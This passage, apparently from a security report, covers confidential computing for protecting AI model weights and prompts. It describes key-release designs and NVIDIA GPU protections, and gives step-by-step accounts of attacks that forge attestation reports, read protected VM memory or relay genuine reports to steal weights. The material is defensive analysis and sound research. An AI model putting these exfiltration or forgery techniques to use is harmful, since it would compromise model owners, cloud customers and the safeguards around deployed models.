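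A separate virtual machine doesn't protect a customer's model if another customer shares the same vulnerable GPU. In their GPUBreach attack, Lin and colleagues copied another program's model out of GPU memory in about 1.5 minutes. A separate virtual machine also doesn't protect the model from the cloud company, which controls the hypervisor.

### Encrypted weights and key release

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a way to run a model on a cloud that its owner doesn't trust. Their design assumes that an attacker may control everything outside the TEE, including the host's operating system, storage and network. It works as follows:

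1. The model owner encrypts the weights and stores them in the cloud. A key management service, which holds keys and decides who may use them, keeps the decryption key.
2. The cloud company starts a TEE containing a loader, a program that can decrypt a model and run it. The loader contains no secrets, because anyone with its file could extract them.
3. The loader copies in the encrypted weights and creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. It sends the key service an attestation report that includes the public key.
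4. The key service checks the report. If it accepts the measurements, it encrypts the decryption key with the temporary public key and sends it to the loader. The host carries the message but can't read it.
5. The loader decrypts the weights inside the TEE, passes them to the GPU and starts answering requests.

Users can protect their prompts similarly, by checking the loader's attestation report and encrypting the prompts with a public key from it. If everything works, this is what each party can read:

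| Party | Weights | Prompts and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Usually keeps a readable copy | No |
| Cloud company | No | Only if users don't encrypt them for the TEE |
| User | No | Her own |
| Intruder on the host | No | Same as the cloud company |

The loader can read everything, so all the parties need to know what it does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting each party inspect the source code. They also recommend a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical program. Without one, whoever built the loader could have added a function that sends out the weights or the prompts and left it out of the source code shown to the others.

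Who can get around these rules depends on where the key service runs. The cloud company's own key service is the most convenient choice, but then the cloud company could use the key itself. An intruder who took over the model owner's administrator account could also use it, by finding the encrypted weights in storage and changing the rule about who may decrypt them, without attacking the TEE.

If the owner runs the key service on its own machine, the cloud company can't change the rule. But the owner has to protect the keys and verify attestation reports correctly, and a mistake in either can expose the weights. A key service inside the TEE would keep the key there permanently, which RAND's two highest security levels effectively require. This is awkward to build because some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the key service might have to run continuously to avoid losing its keys.

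Old loaders are another risk. If the owner replaces a loader after finding a flaw in it but forgets to remove the old measurement from the key service's list, an attacker could start the old loader in a real TEE, get the key with an accurate report, and use the flaw to extract the weights. An attacker might also steal the encrypted file now and wait for a chance to decrypt it, perhaps after a break-in at the key service. The design covers only inference, so an attacker could bypass it by stealing a readable backup left over from training.

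Someone checking a safety evaluation would also need the loader to measure the weights and settings, because the same loader can run many models.

Hiding prompts from the provider can also weaken other safeguards. A provider that can't read conversations can't search them for misuse or decide which accounts to ban. Filters can still run inside the TEE, and the code there could send out abuse warnings, but users would then have to accept a loader that reports on them.

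### NVIDIA's confidential GPUs

The GPU is a separate chip with its own memory, so protecting only the main processor would leave the weights exposed as soon as the loader passed them to the GPU. NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Most public detail about how it works comes from Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University, who combined experiments with NVIDIA's patents, talks and published driver code.

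When the GPU starts, several small processors inside it start in sequence and check that each piece of firmware carries NVIDIA's signature before running it. An old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so the GPU also measures its firmware and settings and signs an attestation report containing 64 measurement records. Software in the confidential virtual machine compares these records with reference values from NVIDIA before it lets the GPU handle any work.

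The virtual machine and the GPU can't read each other's protected memory. To send weights to the GPU, the driver in the virtual machine encrypts them and puts them in unprotected memory that both can reach. The GPU then copies and decrypts them. The host can also read this memory, but the data in it is encrypted. The driver and the GPU agree on a secret at startup and derive 44 keys from it for different purposes. They also keep counters that change with every encrypted transfer, so the receiver rejects an old message if the host sends it again.

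The weights are unencrypted inside the GPU. A firewall on the chip keeps the host out of a protected region that can cover about 90 percent of the GPU's memory. NVIDIA relies on this firewall because the memory chips are in the same package as the processor, and it considers opening the package and tapping the connections too impractical to defend against. A lab able to tap those connections could therefore defeat the protection without breaking any encryption. The GPU erases its memory before moving to another virtual machine, which prevents leaks like LeftoverLocals.

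Confidential inference on a GPU depends on a trusted execution environment (TEE) in the main processor, such as AMD SEV-SNP or Intel TDX. The driver in the virtual machine holds the keys for the encrypted link, and the weights pass through the virtual machine unencrypted on their way to the GPU. A malicious hypervisor that could read the virtual machine's memory could take both the keys and the weights, even if the GPU's own protections worked perfectly.

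### What outside researchers found in 2025

Gu and colleagues scanned the 16 megabytes of address space through which a host controls an H100. With confidential mode on, 99.78 percent of the fields returned zero, which suggests that the firewall was working. But 1,042 fields returned other values. NVIDIA hasn't published what most of the GPU's registers do, so the researchers couldn't determine whether the exposed ones were harmless and asked NVIDIA to explain them.

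They also found that the GPU and the driver encrypt the contents of their messages but leave the headers readable. Someone controlling the host could often infer from the headers what kind of command the driver had sent. Large transfers took longer than small ones, so timing might also reveal information. One of the GPU's processors can decrypt data but can't encrypt it, which leaves some of its completion signals open to tampering.

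None of these weaknesses gave the researchers access to weights or prompts. The more worrying result is that they couldn't check much of the system, because only the driver's kernel module was open source. NVIDIA's patents and presentations were inconsistent about which processor produces the attestation report, and the researchers had to guess how the GPU protects the commands that run a user's program.

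Their tests used one GPU at a time because NVIDIA's software didn't yet support confidential computing across several. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 40 billion 16-bit weights, so many large models wouldn't fit on one. Even with software support, the links between Hopper GPUs would remain unencrypted. Gu and colleagues expected the next generation, Blackwell, to encrypt them.

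In *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), the security company CENSUS tested Intel TDX with H100 GPUs on early-access Google Cloud machines. The main attestation steps worked as expected, and the testers could reproduce several of the measurements, but they couldn't inspect all the source code of the firmware behind one of them. They also pointed out that Intel can recertify attestation keys, which is a reason for customers to check the measurements themselves instead of accepting a verification service's verdict. A customer who wants to keep her data from the cloud company still has to trust the chip makers.

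### The Weight Custody Manifest

Some customers want to run a closed model on their own machines, often because their data can't leave the building or the country. The developer then has to hand over the weights and hope the customer follows the contract. In September 2026, OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing, proposed a format called the Weight Custody Manifest to address this. It applies the same key-release idea to a machine the customer controls.

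The manifest is a file that identifies the weights and lists the conditions for decrypting them, including the measurements of approved serving software and the kinds of attestation required. The developer and a custodian, who runs the key service, both sign it. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a check much like the one in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, with a single-use random number to prove that the attestation report is new.

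Permission also has to be renewed at set intervals. If it lapses, the software must stop serving the model and erase its key, which gives the developer back some ability to withdraw a model. This works only if the approved software complies, and it has no effect on a readable copy that has already leaked. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, OPAQUE's Imran Siddique acknowledges that if the approved software has a function for exporting weights, attestation won't remove it.

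An evaluator could use the manifest to record exactly which weights and serving software she tested. The measurement of a general-purpose loader can't identify either one. Any settings the software receives later would still need a separate record.

There is little evidence so far that the format works. Its public demonstration releases a key for an approved measurement and withholds it for a changed one, but it runs as an ordinary program with synthetic attestation reports and a placeholder key. The 91 accompanying tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on GPU reports. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers, which would be better evidence if others could repeat it. Pogorelec notes that even on real hardware, the key service can't detect a report forged with an extracted signing key.

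## Malicious hypervisors against confidential virtual machines

An attacker can get a false attestation report without extracting a signing key. In three attacks published in 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich got AMD processors to sign reports that described the wrong software. Each attack requires control of the hypervisor, which AMD's SEV-SNP is supposed to keep out of a confidential virtual machine (VM). All three also let the hypervisor read and change the VM's memory.

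### How SEV-SNP keeps the hypervisor out

AMD's first version of this protection, SEV, encrypts each VM's memory with a separate key. The second version, SEV-ES, also protects the VM's registers, the small slots that hold the numbers a processor is working on, whenever the hypervisor takes over the processor.

The same data at the same physical address always produces the same ciphertext, so neither earlier version stops a hypervisor from restoring an old encrypted block. SEV-SNP, the current version, is meant to block this with the reverse map table (RMP). The RMP has an entry for each 4-kilobyte page of memory, recording who owns the page and where it belongs in the owner's address space. The processor checks this entry before it lets the hypervisor write to the page, and the IOMMU makes the same check for devices such as GPUs. The RMP is stored in ordinary memory, and some of its entries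 protect the pages that hold the table.

The Platform Security Processor (PSP), a small processor on the same chip as the main cores, sets all of this up. It runs firmware signed by AMD. The PSP gives the memory controller the keys it uses to encrypt memory, fills in the RMP, measures each VM once at launch and signs the attestation reports. It keeps the VM's measurement and policy in a record called the guest context page. The PSP encrypts this record, but only the RMP prevents the hypervisor from overwriting it.

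The owner can enable debugging in the VM's policy, which lets the hypervisor use the PSP to decrypt any page of the VM's memory or write new data there. The attestation report includes this setting, so a careful customer would reject a VM that allowed debugging.

The owner has to trust the hardware, the PSP's firmware, the processor's microcode (its updatable low-level instructions) and the software inside the VM. SEV-SNP is meant to protect her from the hypervisor and the BIOS (the firmware that starts the machine).

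### Fabricked

An AMD server processor is made of several smaller chips joined by a network called Infinity Fabric, which carries requests between the cores, memory, the PSP and other devices. The BIOS sets some of the network's routing rules at startup. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)*, by the ETH Zurich group, explains that AMD designed the network for machines whose owners trust the BIOS and the hypervisor. Under SEV-SNP, both are untrusted, but they can still change parts of the network's configuration.

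*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) used the routing rules to stop the PSP from filling in the RMP. Some rules send requests to main memory and others send them to devices. The PSP sets and locks the memory rules. The BIOS sets the device rules and is then supposed to send the PSP a request to lock them. The researchers modified the BIOS so that it never sent that request, and the PSP didn't check.

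Control of the device rules would be fairly harmless if they affected only traffic meant for devices. But the researchers found that the network applied the device rules first to everything the PSP sent, including writes to main memory. The attack uses this in four steps:

1. Before SEV-SNP is on, the hypervisor can still write to the memory that will hold the RMP, so it puts entries of its own there.
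2. It adds a device rule that covers the same addresses but leads to no device.
3. It asks the PSP to initialize SEV-SNP. The PSP's writes to the RMP disappear, and the initialization appears to succeed.
4. It removes the rule. The RMP still contains the hypervisor's entries, which let it edit the table whenever it likes.

The hypervisor can now overwrite the guest context page. The page is still encrypted, so the hypervisor can't choose the result freely, but the researchers found two changes that don't require the key.

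The first attack enables debugging. If the hypervisor alters the ciphertext around the debug setting, the PSP decrypts that block to random-looking data, which turns the setting on about half the time. The hypervisor can repeat this until it works. Over 1,006 runs, success took an average of 1.97 tries and 1.59 milliseconds, and the VM couldn't detect the failed tries. Once debugging was on, the PSP would read or write the VM's memory at the hypervisor's request.

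The second change, which worked every time, lets the hypervisor forge an attestation report. The hypervisor starts the approved software in a VM and saves the encrypted measurement from the VM's record. It then starts an altered version and replaces that VM's encrypted measurement with the saved one. When the altered VM requests a report, the PSP signs one that describes the approved software.

Schlüter and colleagues demonstrated Fabricked on one processor, an EPYC 9135 from AMD's Zen 5 generation. They didn't have a suitable motherboard for the older Zen 3 and Zen 4 generations, and they decided against testing a rented cloud server because faulty firmware could have disabled it. Nobody has publicly shown the attack on a commercial cloud.

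Fabricked requires a modified BIOS, which would stop some attackers because many motherboards run only firmware signed by their maker. This is less of an obstacle for a cloud company, which may design its own motherboards. Fabricked is therefore a more realistic threat from the company that owns the servers than from an intruder who has taken over a hypervisor.

### BreakFAST, Staleus and Mior

BreakFAST works without a modified BIOS. Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde found in *BREAKFAST* that the hypervisor could change the addresses at which certain components on the chip respond. They moved a component's address range on top of memory that the PSP was about to use. The hypervisor then requested that the PSP copy data for a dummy VM that allowed debugging. The PSP checked that the address belonged to main memory and made the copy, but the data went into the component's settings. The hypervisor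 isn't allowed to change these settings itself, but the PSP can because it has the highest privileges on the chip. Security researchers call this a confused deputy attack, because a trusted program uses its privileges on an attacker's behalf.

The researchers used this method to turn off the IOMMU's ownership checks. An ordinary graphics card under the hypervisor's control could then read and write protected memory, including the guest context page. They turned on debugging in all 100,000 trials, taking 3.2 milliseconds on average, and forged attestation reports every time. Turning off the checks takes another 133 milliseconds, but the attacker has to do it only once per server boot.

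The hypervisor can restore the original record after reading or changing the VM. Regular requests for new attestation reports probably wouldn't expose the attack, because the requests pass through the hypervisor, which could restore the record before forwarding them.

In *Staleus* (2026), Schlüter and Shinde targeted the processor's caches, which hold recent copies of data from main memory. The PSP's requests normally check the caches for a newer copy, but the researchers found a setting that let the hypervisor turn off this check. The PSP could then read an old value from main memory, or write a new value that a cached copy later overwrote. Either way, a read could return an outdated value. The researchers used this to alter the guest context page and turn on debugging. The attack required control of only the hypervisor and worked every time.

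Like Fabricked, Mior exploits the routing rules and needs a modified BIOS. It sends the PSP's writes to the memory of a graphics card that the attacker controls, whereas in Fabricked they disappeared. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the researchers believe that the PSP reads the values back to check them, and the card can return the correct ones. The initialization finishes without errors, but part of the real RMP remains unset. The hypervisor could then read and write the VM's memory in all 1,000 attempts. In another test, the researchers forged a report. Both tests worked with ciphertext hiding turned on. This optional feature stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted memory.

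| Attack | What the attacker must control | Tested on | Success rate | Forged report? | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and BIOS | Zen 5 | 100% | Yes | Firmware for EPYC 7003 dated December 15, 2025 |
| BreakFAST | Hypervisor and a device such as a GPU | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | 100% | Yes | AMD bulletin in May 2026 |
| Staleus | Hypervisor | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | 100% | Probably possible | AMD advisory; research paper in August 2026 |
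| Mior | Hypervisor, BIOS and a device such as a GPU | Zen 5 | 100% | Yes | PSP firmware dated August 12, 2026; platform firmware planned for December |

Other processors may also be vulnerable. AMD's fixes for Fabricked cover the EPYC 7003 series, which is Zen 3. The Mior researchers think Zen 3 and Zen 4 may be affected, but they couldn't change the BIOS on those machines to find out.

Each attack uses a different flaw, and the fix for Fabricked doesn't stop Mior. *RMPocalypse* (2025), an earlier attack by the ETH Zurich group, also corrupted the RMP during startup and affected Zen 3, 4 and 5. The group argues that Infinity Fabric connects too many interdependent components for anyone to test every configuration. After five successful attacks in about a year, SEV-SNP may well need more fixes.

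### StackWarp and Skyfall

The StackWarp attack, disclosed in January 2026, can change what a VM does without changing the RMP. A program keeps temporary data, and the addresses it should return to after finishing a task, in an area of memory called the stack. A number called the stack pointer marks the program's current place in the stack. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues changed this number inside a protected VM by interfering with the part of the processor that updates it. The VM's software could then read the wrong data or jump to the wrong instruction.

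The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* reports that the attack lets someone who controls the host run code inside the VM and gain administrative privileges there. The flaw affects Zen 1 through Zen 5 processors. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker does not need to see decrypted memory and could be a dishonest cloud employee or a sophisticated intruder, but real attacks are unlikely.

A StackWarp attacker takes over the VM after it has started with the approved software, so the measurement is correct and the attacker doesn't need to forge an attestation report.

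Skyfall, an attack by researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, only reads data. The hypervisor deliberately makes a VM fail to start after the processor has loaded some of the VM's saved state into its cache. The processor then skips its usual cleanup, and the hypervisor can recover the data through small differences in timing. The processor uses a short hash of an address to guess where in the cache to look. Two addresses can share a hash, so an attacker can choose one of her own that leads the processor to the secret data. The attack builds on timing flaws that AMD disclosed in July 2025 and exploits gaps in the fixes for them.

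The researchers recovered register values and a disk-encryption key from a test VM. They made this easier by changing the VM's kernel to pause when the key was in the registers. They say a real attacker could instead step through the VM's instructions one at a time until the key appeared. Skyfall can also read the VM's memory, but with restrictions.

### What an attacker could do to a model

None of these six studies attacked a language model, so what follows is inferred from their attacks on other VMs. Schlüter and colleagues do cite two earlier attacks on smaller neural networks, HyperTheft and CipherSteal, which used visible ciphertext to leak the networks' weights and users' inputs.

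**Reading** the VM's memory would expose prompts, answers and any weights it holds. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights fills about 3.4 million pages, and the debugging function decrypts one page at a time, so Skyfall may be a poor tool for copying weights directly. An attacker might find it easier to use Skyfall to read the key to the stored weights, then decrypt the whole file elsewhere. If the model runs on a confidential GPU, the VM also holds the keys for its encrypted link to the GPU.

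An attacker who could write to the VM's memory could change the model's behavior by editing the system prompt, disabling a filter or altering the weights before the VM sends them to the GPU. These changes would come after the PSP measured the VM, so a genuine attestation report would still show the original measurement. StackWarp could have the same effect, because it could let the attacker run code inside the VM with administrative privileges and so change the serving software.

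An attacker who can forge a report could run altered software from the start. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, an altered loader with a forged measurement could obtain the key to the weights and send the weights out. A customer who saw the same false report could believe she was using the software an evaluator had tested. She could still test the model's answers, but that wouldn't reveal stolen weights and could miss a narrow change.

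### Intel TDX

Intel's TDX has had fewer published failures against software attacks, but the 2024 Heckler attack affected both TDX and SEV-SNP. SecurityWeek's *Confidential VMs Hacked via New Ahoi Attacks* describes Heckler as an attack in which a malicious hypervisor sends false interrupts to a VM. An interrupt makes a processor stop what it is doing and run other code, so the hypervisor could change what the VM's software did by choosing when to send one.

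TDX has no separate security processor like the PSP, so Staleus doesn't apply to it. Intel checks the BIOS's configuration with signed code that runs on the main processor. In a review of TDX, Google's security research team, Project Zero, looked for ways that a malicious BIOS could break it and found none, but complained about missing specifications and source code. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to study Intel's network too, but gave up because Intel hasn't documented how it checks the configuration.

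This makes the comparison with AMD difficult. The ETH Zurich researchers could find AMD's flaws partly because AMD has published source code for the PSP and for some startup software. The smaller number of attacks on TDX may mean that Intel's design is stronger or that outsiders have had less material to study.

### AMD's response

AMD accepted the interconnect attacks as security flaws, which was consistent with its design treating the hypervisor and BIOS as untrusted. It issued fixes or advisories for them but described the damage more cautiously than the researchers did. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* rates Fabricked 5.9 out of 10 and lists a loss of integrity but no loss of confidentiality, although Schlüter and colleagues had been able to read a VM's memory. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes Staleus as a way to lose a VM's recent updates, which could undermine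 its integrity, while the researchers report that it leads to full read and write access.

AMD doesn't treat every attack by a hypervisor as a new flaw. PowerHooK, an attack from Graz University of Technology, extracts parts of encryption keys by measuring the processor's power use. AMD (2026) called it another way to exploit known weaknesses and issued no new patch. It noted that an SEV-SNP setting can block the hypervisor's access to the power measurements, and advised programmers to write code whose timing and power use don't depend on secrets. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms that the company doesn't promise that SEV-SNP will prevent physical attacks.

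### Why a verifier must reject old firmware

An attestation report includes version numbers for the PSP's firmware, the microcode and other low-level code. When AMD fixes a flaw, it often publishes the lowest version that a verifier should accept. Thomas-Krenn's *AMD Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), a server maker's list of fixes, gives a minimum version of 0x1D (29 in decimal) for Fabricked on the EPYC 7003 series.

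A verifier that ignores these numbers gets little benefit from the patches. The operator decides which firmware a server runs, so a dishonest operator could keep the old version and exploit its flaw. AMD signed the old firmware, so the report's signature would be valid. The forged measurement would also match the approved software, leaving the version number as the only sign of trouble.

The published forgeries replace the VM's measurement but don't change the firmware version. AMD's chips derive their signing keys partly from the firmware version, which makes it hard for an operator to present old firmware as new. The microcode version matters for the same reason. In 2025, AMD disclosed a flaw that let an administrator load malicious microcode and break the protection of SEV-SNP VMs.

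Fixes can take months to reach servers. Schlüter and colleagues reported Fabricked to AMD on August 3, 2025, and AMD's platform firmware for the EPYC 7003 series is dated December 15, more than four months later. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* dates the public disclosure to April 2026. BreakFAST took about as long to become public. The researchers reported it on September 26, 2025, and agreed with AMD to disclose it on May 12, 2026 (*BreakFAST*, 2026).

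AMD gives its firmware to server makers, who turn it into BIOS updates for their own machines, and AMD (2026) tells customers to get the update from those companies. A cloud company then has to install the update across its servers, and its customers may also have to act. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reports that, for three other flaws in AMD processors, Google Cloud told customers to update their operating systems and then stop and restart their VMs.

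Some attacks become public before this process is complete. The Hacker News described Mior and Skyfall on November 13, 2026. AMD had listed PSP firmware for Mior and microcode for Skyfall, both dated August 12, but planned to give server makers the platform firmware for Skyfall later in November and for Mior in December.

A verifier therefore has to decide how quickly to raise the minimum firmware version. Raising it as soon as AMD announces a fix may cut off honest providers whose server makers haven't supplied the update, but waiting may lead her to accept forged reports. To keep her results useful, an evaluator should record the firmware versions along with the measurement, so that others can tell which flaws the machine had.

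Even a strict verifier can reject only versions that she knows are faulty. From August 2025 until April 2026, AMD and the researchers knew about Fabricked, but customers didn't. Schlüter and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure in this field is awkward because cloud companies need to hear about a flaw before their customers do, so that they can install the fix, but they are also the potential attackers. The researchers told only AMD and left the company to coordinate with everyone else.

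## Forged and relayed attestations

A verifier who insists on the latest firmware can still accept a false attestation report. In October 2025, researchers used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract an attestation key from a fully updated Intel server, which let them sign reports describing any software they liked. A report can also be genuine but come from a different machine than the one answering the customer.

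### Reading encrypted memory from the outside

Data travel between a server's processor and its memory modules over wires called the memory bus. An interposer is a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a module, so the signals pass through it. Someone who uses an interposer to watch a TEE's memory traffic sees only ciphertext.

The ciphertext still reveals patterns, because Intel's server chips use the same kind of repeatable encryption as AMD's. A watcher can't decrypt a block but can recognize it when it appears again at the same address. If they know what a program was writing, they can record the ciphertext with its value and gradually build a dictionary. Intel's earlier version of SGX, for PCs, didn't have this weakness, but it supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory. Intel adopted the server design to raise the limit to one terabyte, and Chuang, Seto and colleagues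 call the change a step back in *TEE.fail*.

The first two attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, targeted servers with older DDR4 memory. Keysight (2025) puts the cost of the equipment at about $1,000 for WireTap and under $50 for Battering RAM. WireTap only recorded traffic, which was enough for a dictionary attack on SGX. Battering RAM interfered with the address signals so that two addresses led to the same memory cell, which let an attacker put old ciphertext back or move it elsewhere. This interference began only after startup, when the processor had finished checking for such overlaps. Battering RAM's developers could read and write SGX memory and falsify attestation on AMD SEV-SNP. Battering RAM doesn't work on DDR5, the memory in current servers, because DDR5 uses a different command format.

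### TEE.fail

In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues extended the WireTap attack to DDR5 memory. They monitored the memory bus for under $1,000, using second-hand equipment, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000.

Their device could monitor only one memory channel, and an Intel server needs at least eight memory modules to run SGX or TDX. They therefore modified the operating system to place the data they wanted on the module they were monitoring. They also forced the processor to fetch those data from memory instead of its caches, and controlled the protected program's progress so they knew which step each signal belonged to.

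The researchers targeted an Intel program that certifies the keys used to sign SGX and TDX reports. The program signs those keys with its own key, which Intel has certified. To produce a signature, it picks a secret random number $k$ and multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by it. To save time, it first prepares a table of small multiples of that point, then works through $k$ a few bits at a time, looking up one entry for each group of bits. The researchers recorded the ciphertext of every entry as the program filled the table. When the program later read an entry, the ciphertext revealed which one it was, and therefore the corresponding bits of $k$.

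A signature consists of two public numbers, $r$ and $s$, where

$$s = k^{-1}(h + rd) \bmod n.$$

Here $h$ is a hash of the signed message, $n$ is a public constant and $d$ is the private key. Anyone who learns $k$ can solve for the key:

$$d = r^{-1}(sk - h) \bmod n.$$

A single signature was enough for the researchers to certify their own attestation keys and sign SGX or TDX reports on any computer, even one without a TEE. The machine they attacked had Intel's "UpToDate" status, so strict firmware version requirements would not have exposed the forgeries.

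On AMD's Zen 5 processors, researchers recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, running inside a confidential VM. Ciphertext hiding didn't prevent this because it works only against the hypervisor. AMD's own attestation secrets can leak even without physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the seed behind them on EPYC Milan chips.

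### Passing NVIDIA's check with another computer's report

Chuang and colleagues used their forged TDX reports against dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running applications inside TDX. They tried two applications that relied on dstack: a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection.

The researchers took an NVIDIA report from a different computer and presented it as their own, so they didn't need to extract a GPU's key. A customer normally depends on the software in the confidential VM to check that the VM's own GPU produced the report. When the VM's report is forged, nothing connects the GPU's report to the machine doing the work.

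As with the forged AMD reports, an attacker could use this to deceive a customer about which model is answering or to get the key that decrypts a model's weights.

### DDRop

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) forged TDX reports without extracting a key. Their interposer makes a memory module ignore selected writes. DDR5 modules check each command for errors, discard faulty ones and alert the processor. The interposer corrupts the command for a write and then blocks the alert, so the processor continues as though the write had succeeded.

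The old data stay in memory, and the processor accepts them because the encryption in TDX, server versions of SGX and SEV-SNP doesn't guarantee freshness. To forge a TDX report, an attacker who controls the server's software uses this as follows:

1. The attacker puts chosen data in memory that will become part of their own VM's page table.
2. Intel's TDX firmware takes over that memory and writes empty entries to clear it. The interposer drops those writes.
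3. The leftover data decrypt to page-table entries that give the attacker's own VM access to any physical address.
4. The VM overwrites the stored measurement of its own launch with the measurement of approved software, then requests a report. The firmware signs it.

Taking over the page table works every time. TDX's optional cryptographic integrity mode detects some tampering, but it doesn't prevent this forgery, because the attacker's VM is changing a record encrypted with its own key. In the default mode, an attacker can also turn on debugging in another customer's VM and copy its memory, much as Fabricked does on AMD processors.

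The parts for a DDRop device cost $159 when bought for ten devices at a time, excluding labor and development. The researchers have published the designs, so anyone copying the device would avoid much of the development cost. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), earlier DDR5 devices had to slow the memory bus to suit second-hand lab equipment, which made them easier to notice. DDRop runs at full speed. An attacker can install it in minutes and do the rest in software.

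| Attack | Memory | What the device does | Cost | Reports forged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Records traffic | About $1,000 | Intel SGX |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirects addresses | Under $50 | AMD SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Records traffic | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX |
| DDRop | DDR5 | Drops writes | $159 in parts | Intel TDX |

If Intel learned that someone had stolen a key with TEE.fail, it could revoke that key. DDRop doesn't leak a key, so there is no stolen key to revoke, and the forged report carries a real signature from the machine's own hardware.

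### Genuine reports from the wrong machine

An operator may not need to forge an attestation report, because it can answer a customer from one server, forward her challenge to a TEE on another, and pass back the TEE's genuine report.

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a simpler version of this problem in Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features on WhatsApp messages inside TEEs. Before the service launched, its attestation reports contained no number chosen by the client. An attacker who broke into one TEE once could have copied its report and connection keys, then used them indefinitely on a fake server anywhere. Meta fixed this by including in each report the random number that the client sends at the start of a TLS connection. Attackers can no longer reuse an old report, but they can still forward the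 new number to a real TEE and get a new report.

To prevent forwarding, the report has to be tied to the encrypted connection. A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the client and server exchange public values called key shares and use them to compute a shared secret. The server then sends its certificate and signs the exchange with the matching private key. Finally, both sides derive the keys that encrypt the customer's data. Several services send their attestation report during this handshake. The report contains a short field that software can fill with any value and that the hardware signs, so designers use this field to link the report to the connection.

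In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) tested seven choices of value with ProVerif, a program that analyzes mathematical models of security protocols. None of the seven prevented relay attacks.

| Value in the report | Known users |
|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's Private Processing, originally |
| Separate nonce for attestation | None listed |
| Early exporter (a value derived from the client's first message) | None listed |
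| Server's public key | None listed |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | None listed |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium project, Meta's updated design |
| Attestation nonce, server's public key and early exporter | A proposed internet standard, later withdrawn |

If the field contains only a nonce, the attacker can send that nonce to a genuine TEE, get a report containing it and complete the client's connection with their own keys. Adding the server's public key makes this harder because the attacker needs the matching private key, which is supposed to stay inside the TEE. An attacker who steals that key can present the genuine report, sign the handshake and read everything the client sends. The early exporter can't identify the server's end of the connection because it depends only on the client's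 message.

The researchers checked whether the two ends of a connection agree. Suppose that a client accepts report $e$ on a connection with secret $x$, and that a server produced $e$ for a connection with secret $y$. A sound design guarantees that

$$\mathrm{Client}(e,x) \wedge \mathrm{Server}(e,y) \Rightarrow x = y.$$

The guarantee is weakest if $x$ and $y$ are the shared secrets from the key shares and strongest if they are the keys that encrypt the customer's data. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026) reports that none of the designs provided even the weakest version. Trail of Bits had audited Meta's service without finding the relay attack, and Sardar points out that the auditors didn't use formal methods. But the auditors did recommend basing the attestation on the record of the whole handshake, which goes further than the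 fix Meta chose.

The underlying problem is that the server sends its report before the keys for the customer's data exist, so the report can't contain anything that depends on them. Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the handshake instead, which requires the client to wait for a valid report before sending anything confidential. In *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026), Gu, Chen and colleagues propose attesting that the server's key share came from inside the protected VM, and holding back outgoing traffic until the check succeeds. An attacker who substituted their own key share would then fail the check.

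Some developers have changed their approach. The Confidential Computing Consortium project closed its code repository in July 2026, and in September Privasys switched to attestation after the handshake. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) described Contrast and Meta's service as still vulnerable that month. That assessment may be out of date for Meta, which revised its white paper, *Private Processing for WhatsApp*, on October 20.

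### The dispute over severity

The flaw's official record lists Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected and rates the severity at 7.5 out of 10, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026). Sardar and colleagues compare this with 5.9 for Fabricked and no score for TEE.fail, and call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) gave a similar impression.

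Cocos AI's developers accept the analysis but consider the attack difficult. In *TLS and TEEs*, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina point out that the attacker has to steal a private key from the TEE and intercept the customer's connection. Cocos creates a new key for every connection, so the attacker has little time to use a stolen one. Van Lare, whose company Anjuna sells a different design, stresses in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (2026) that the researchers broke a way of using attestation, not the hardware behind it.

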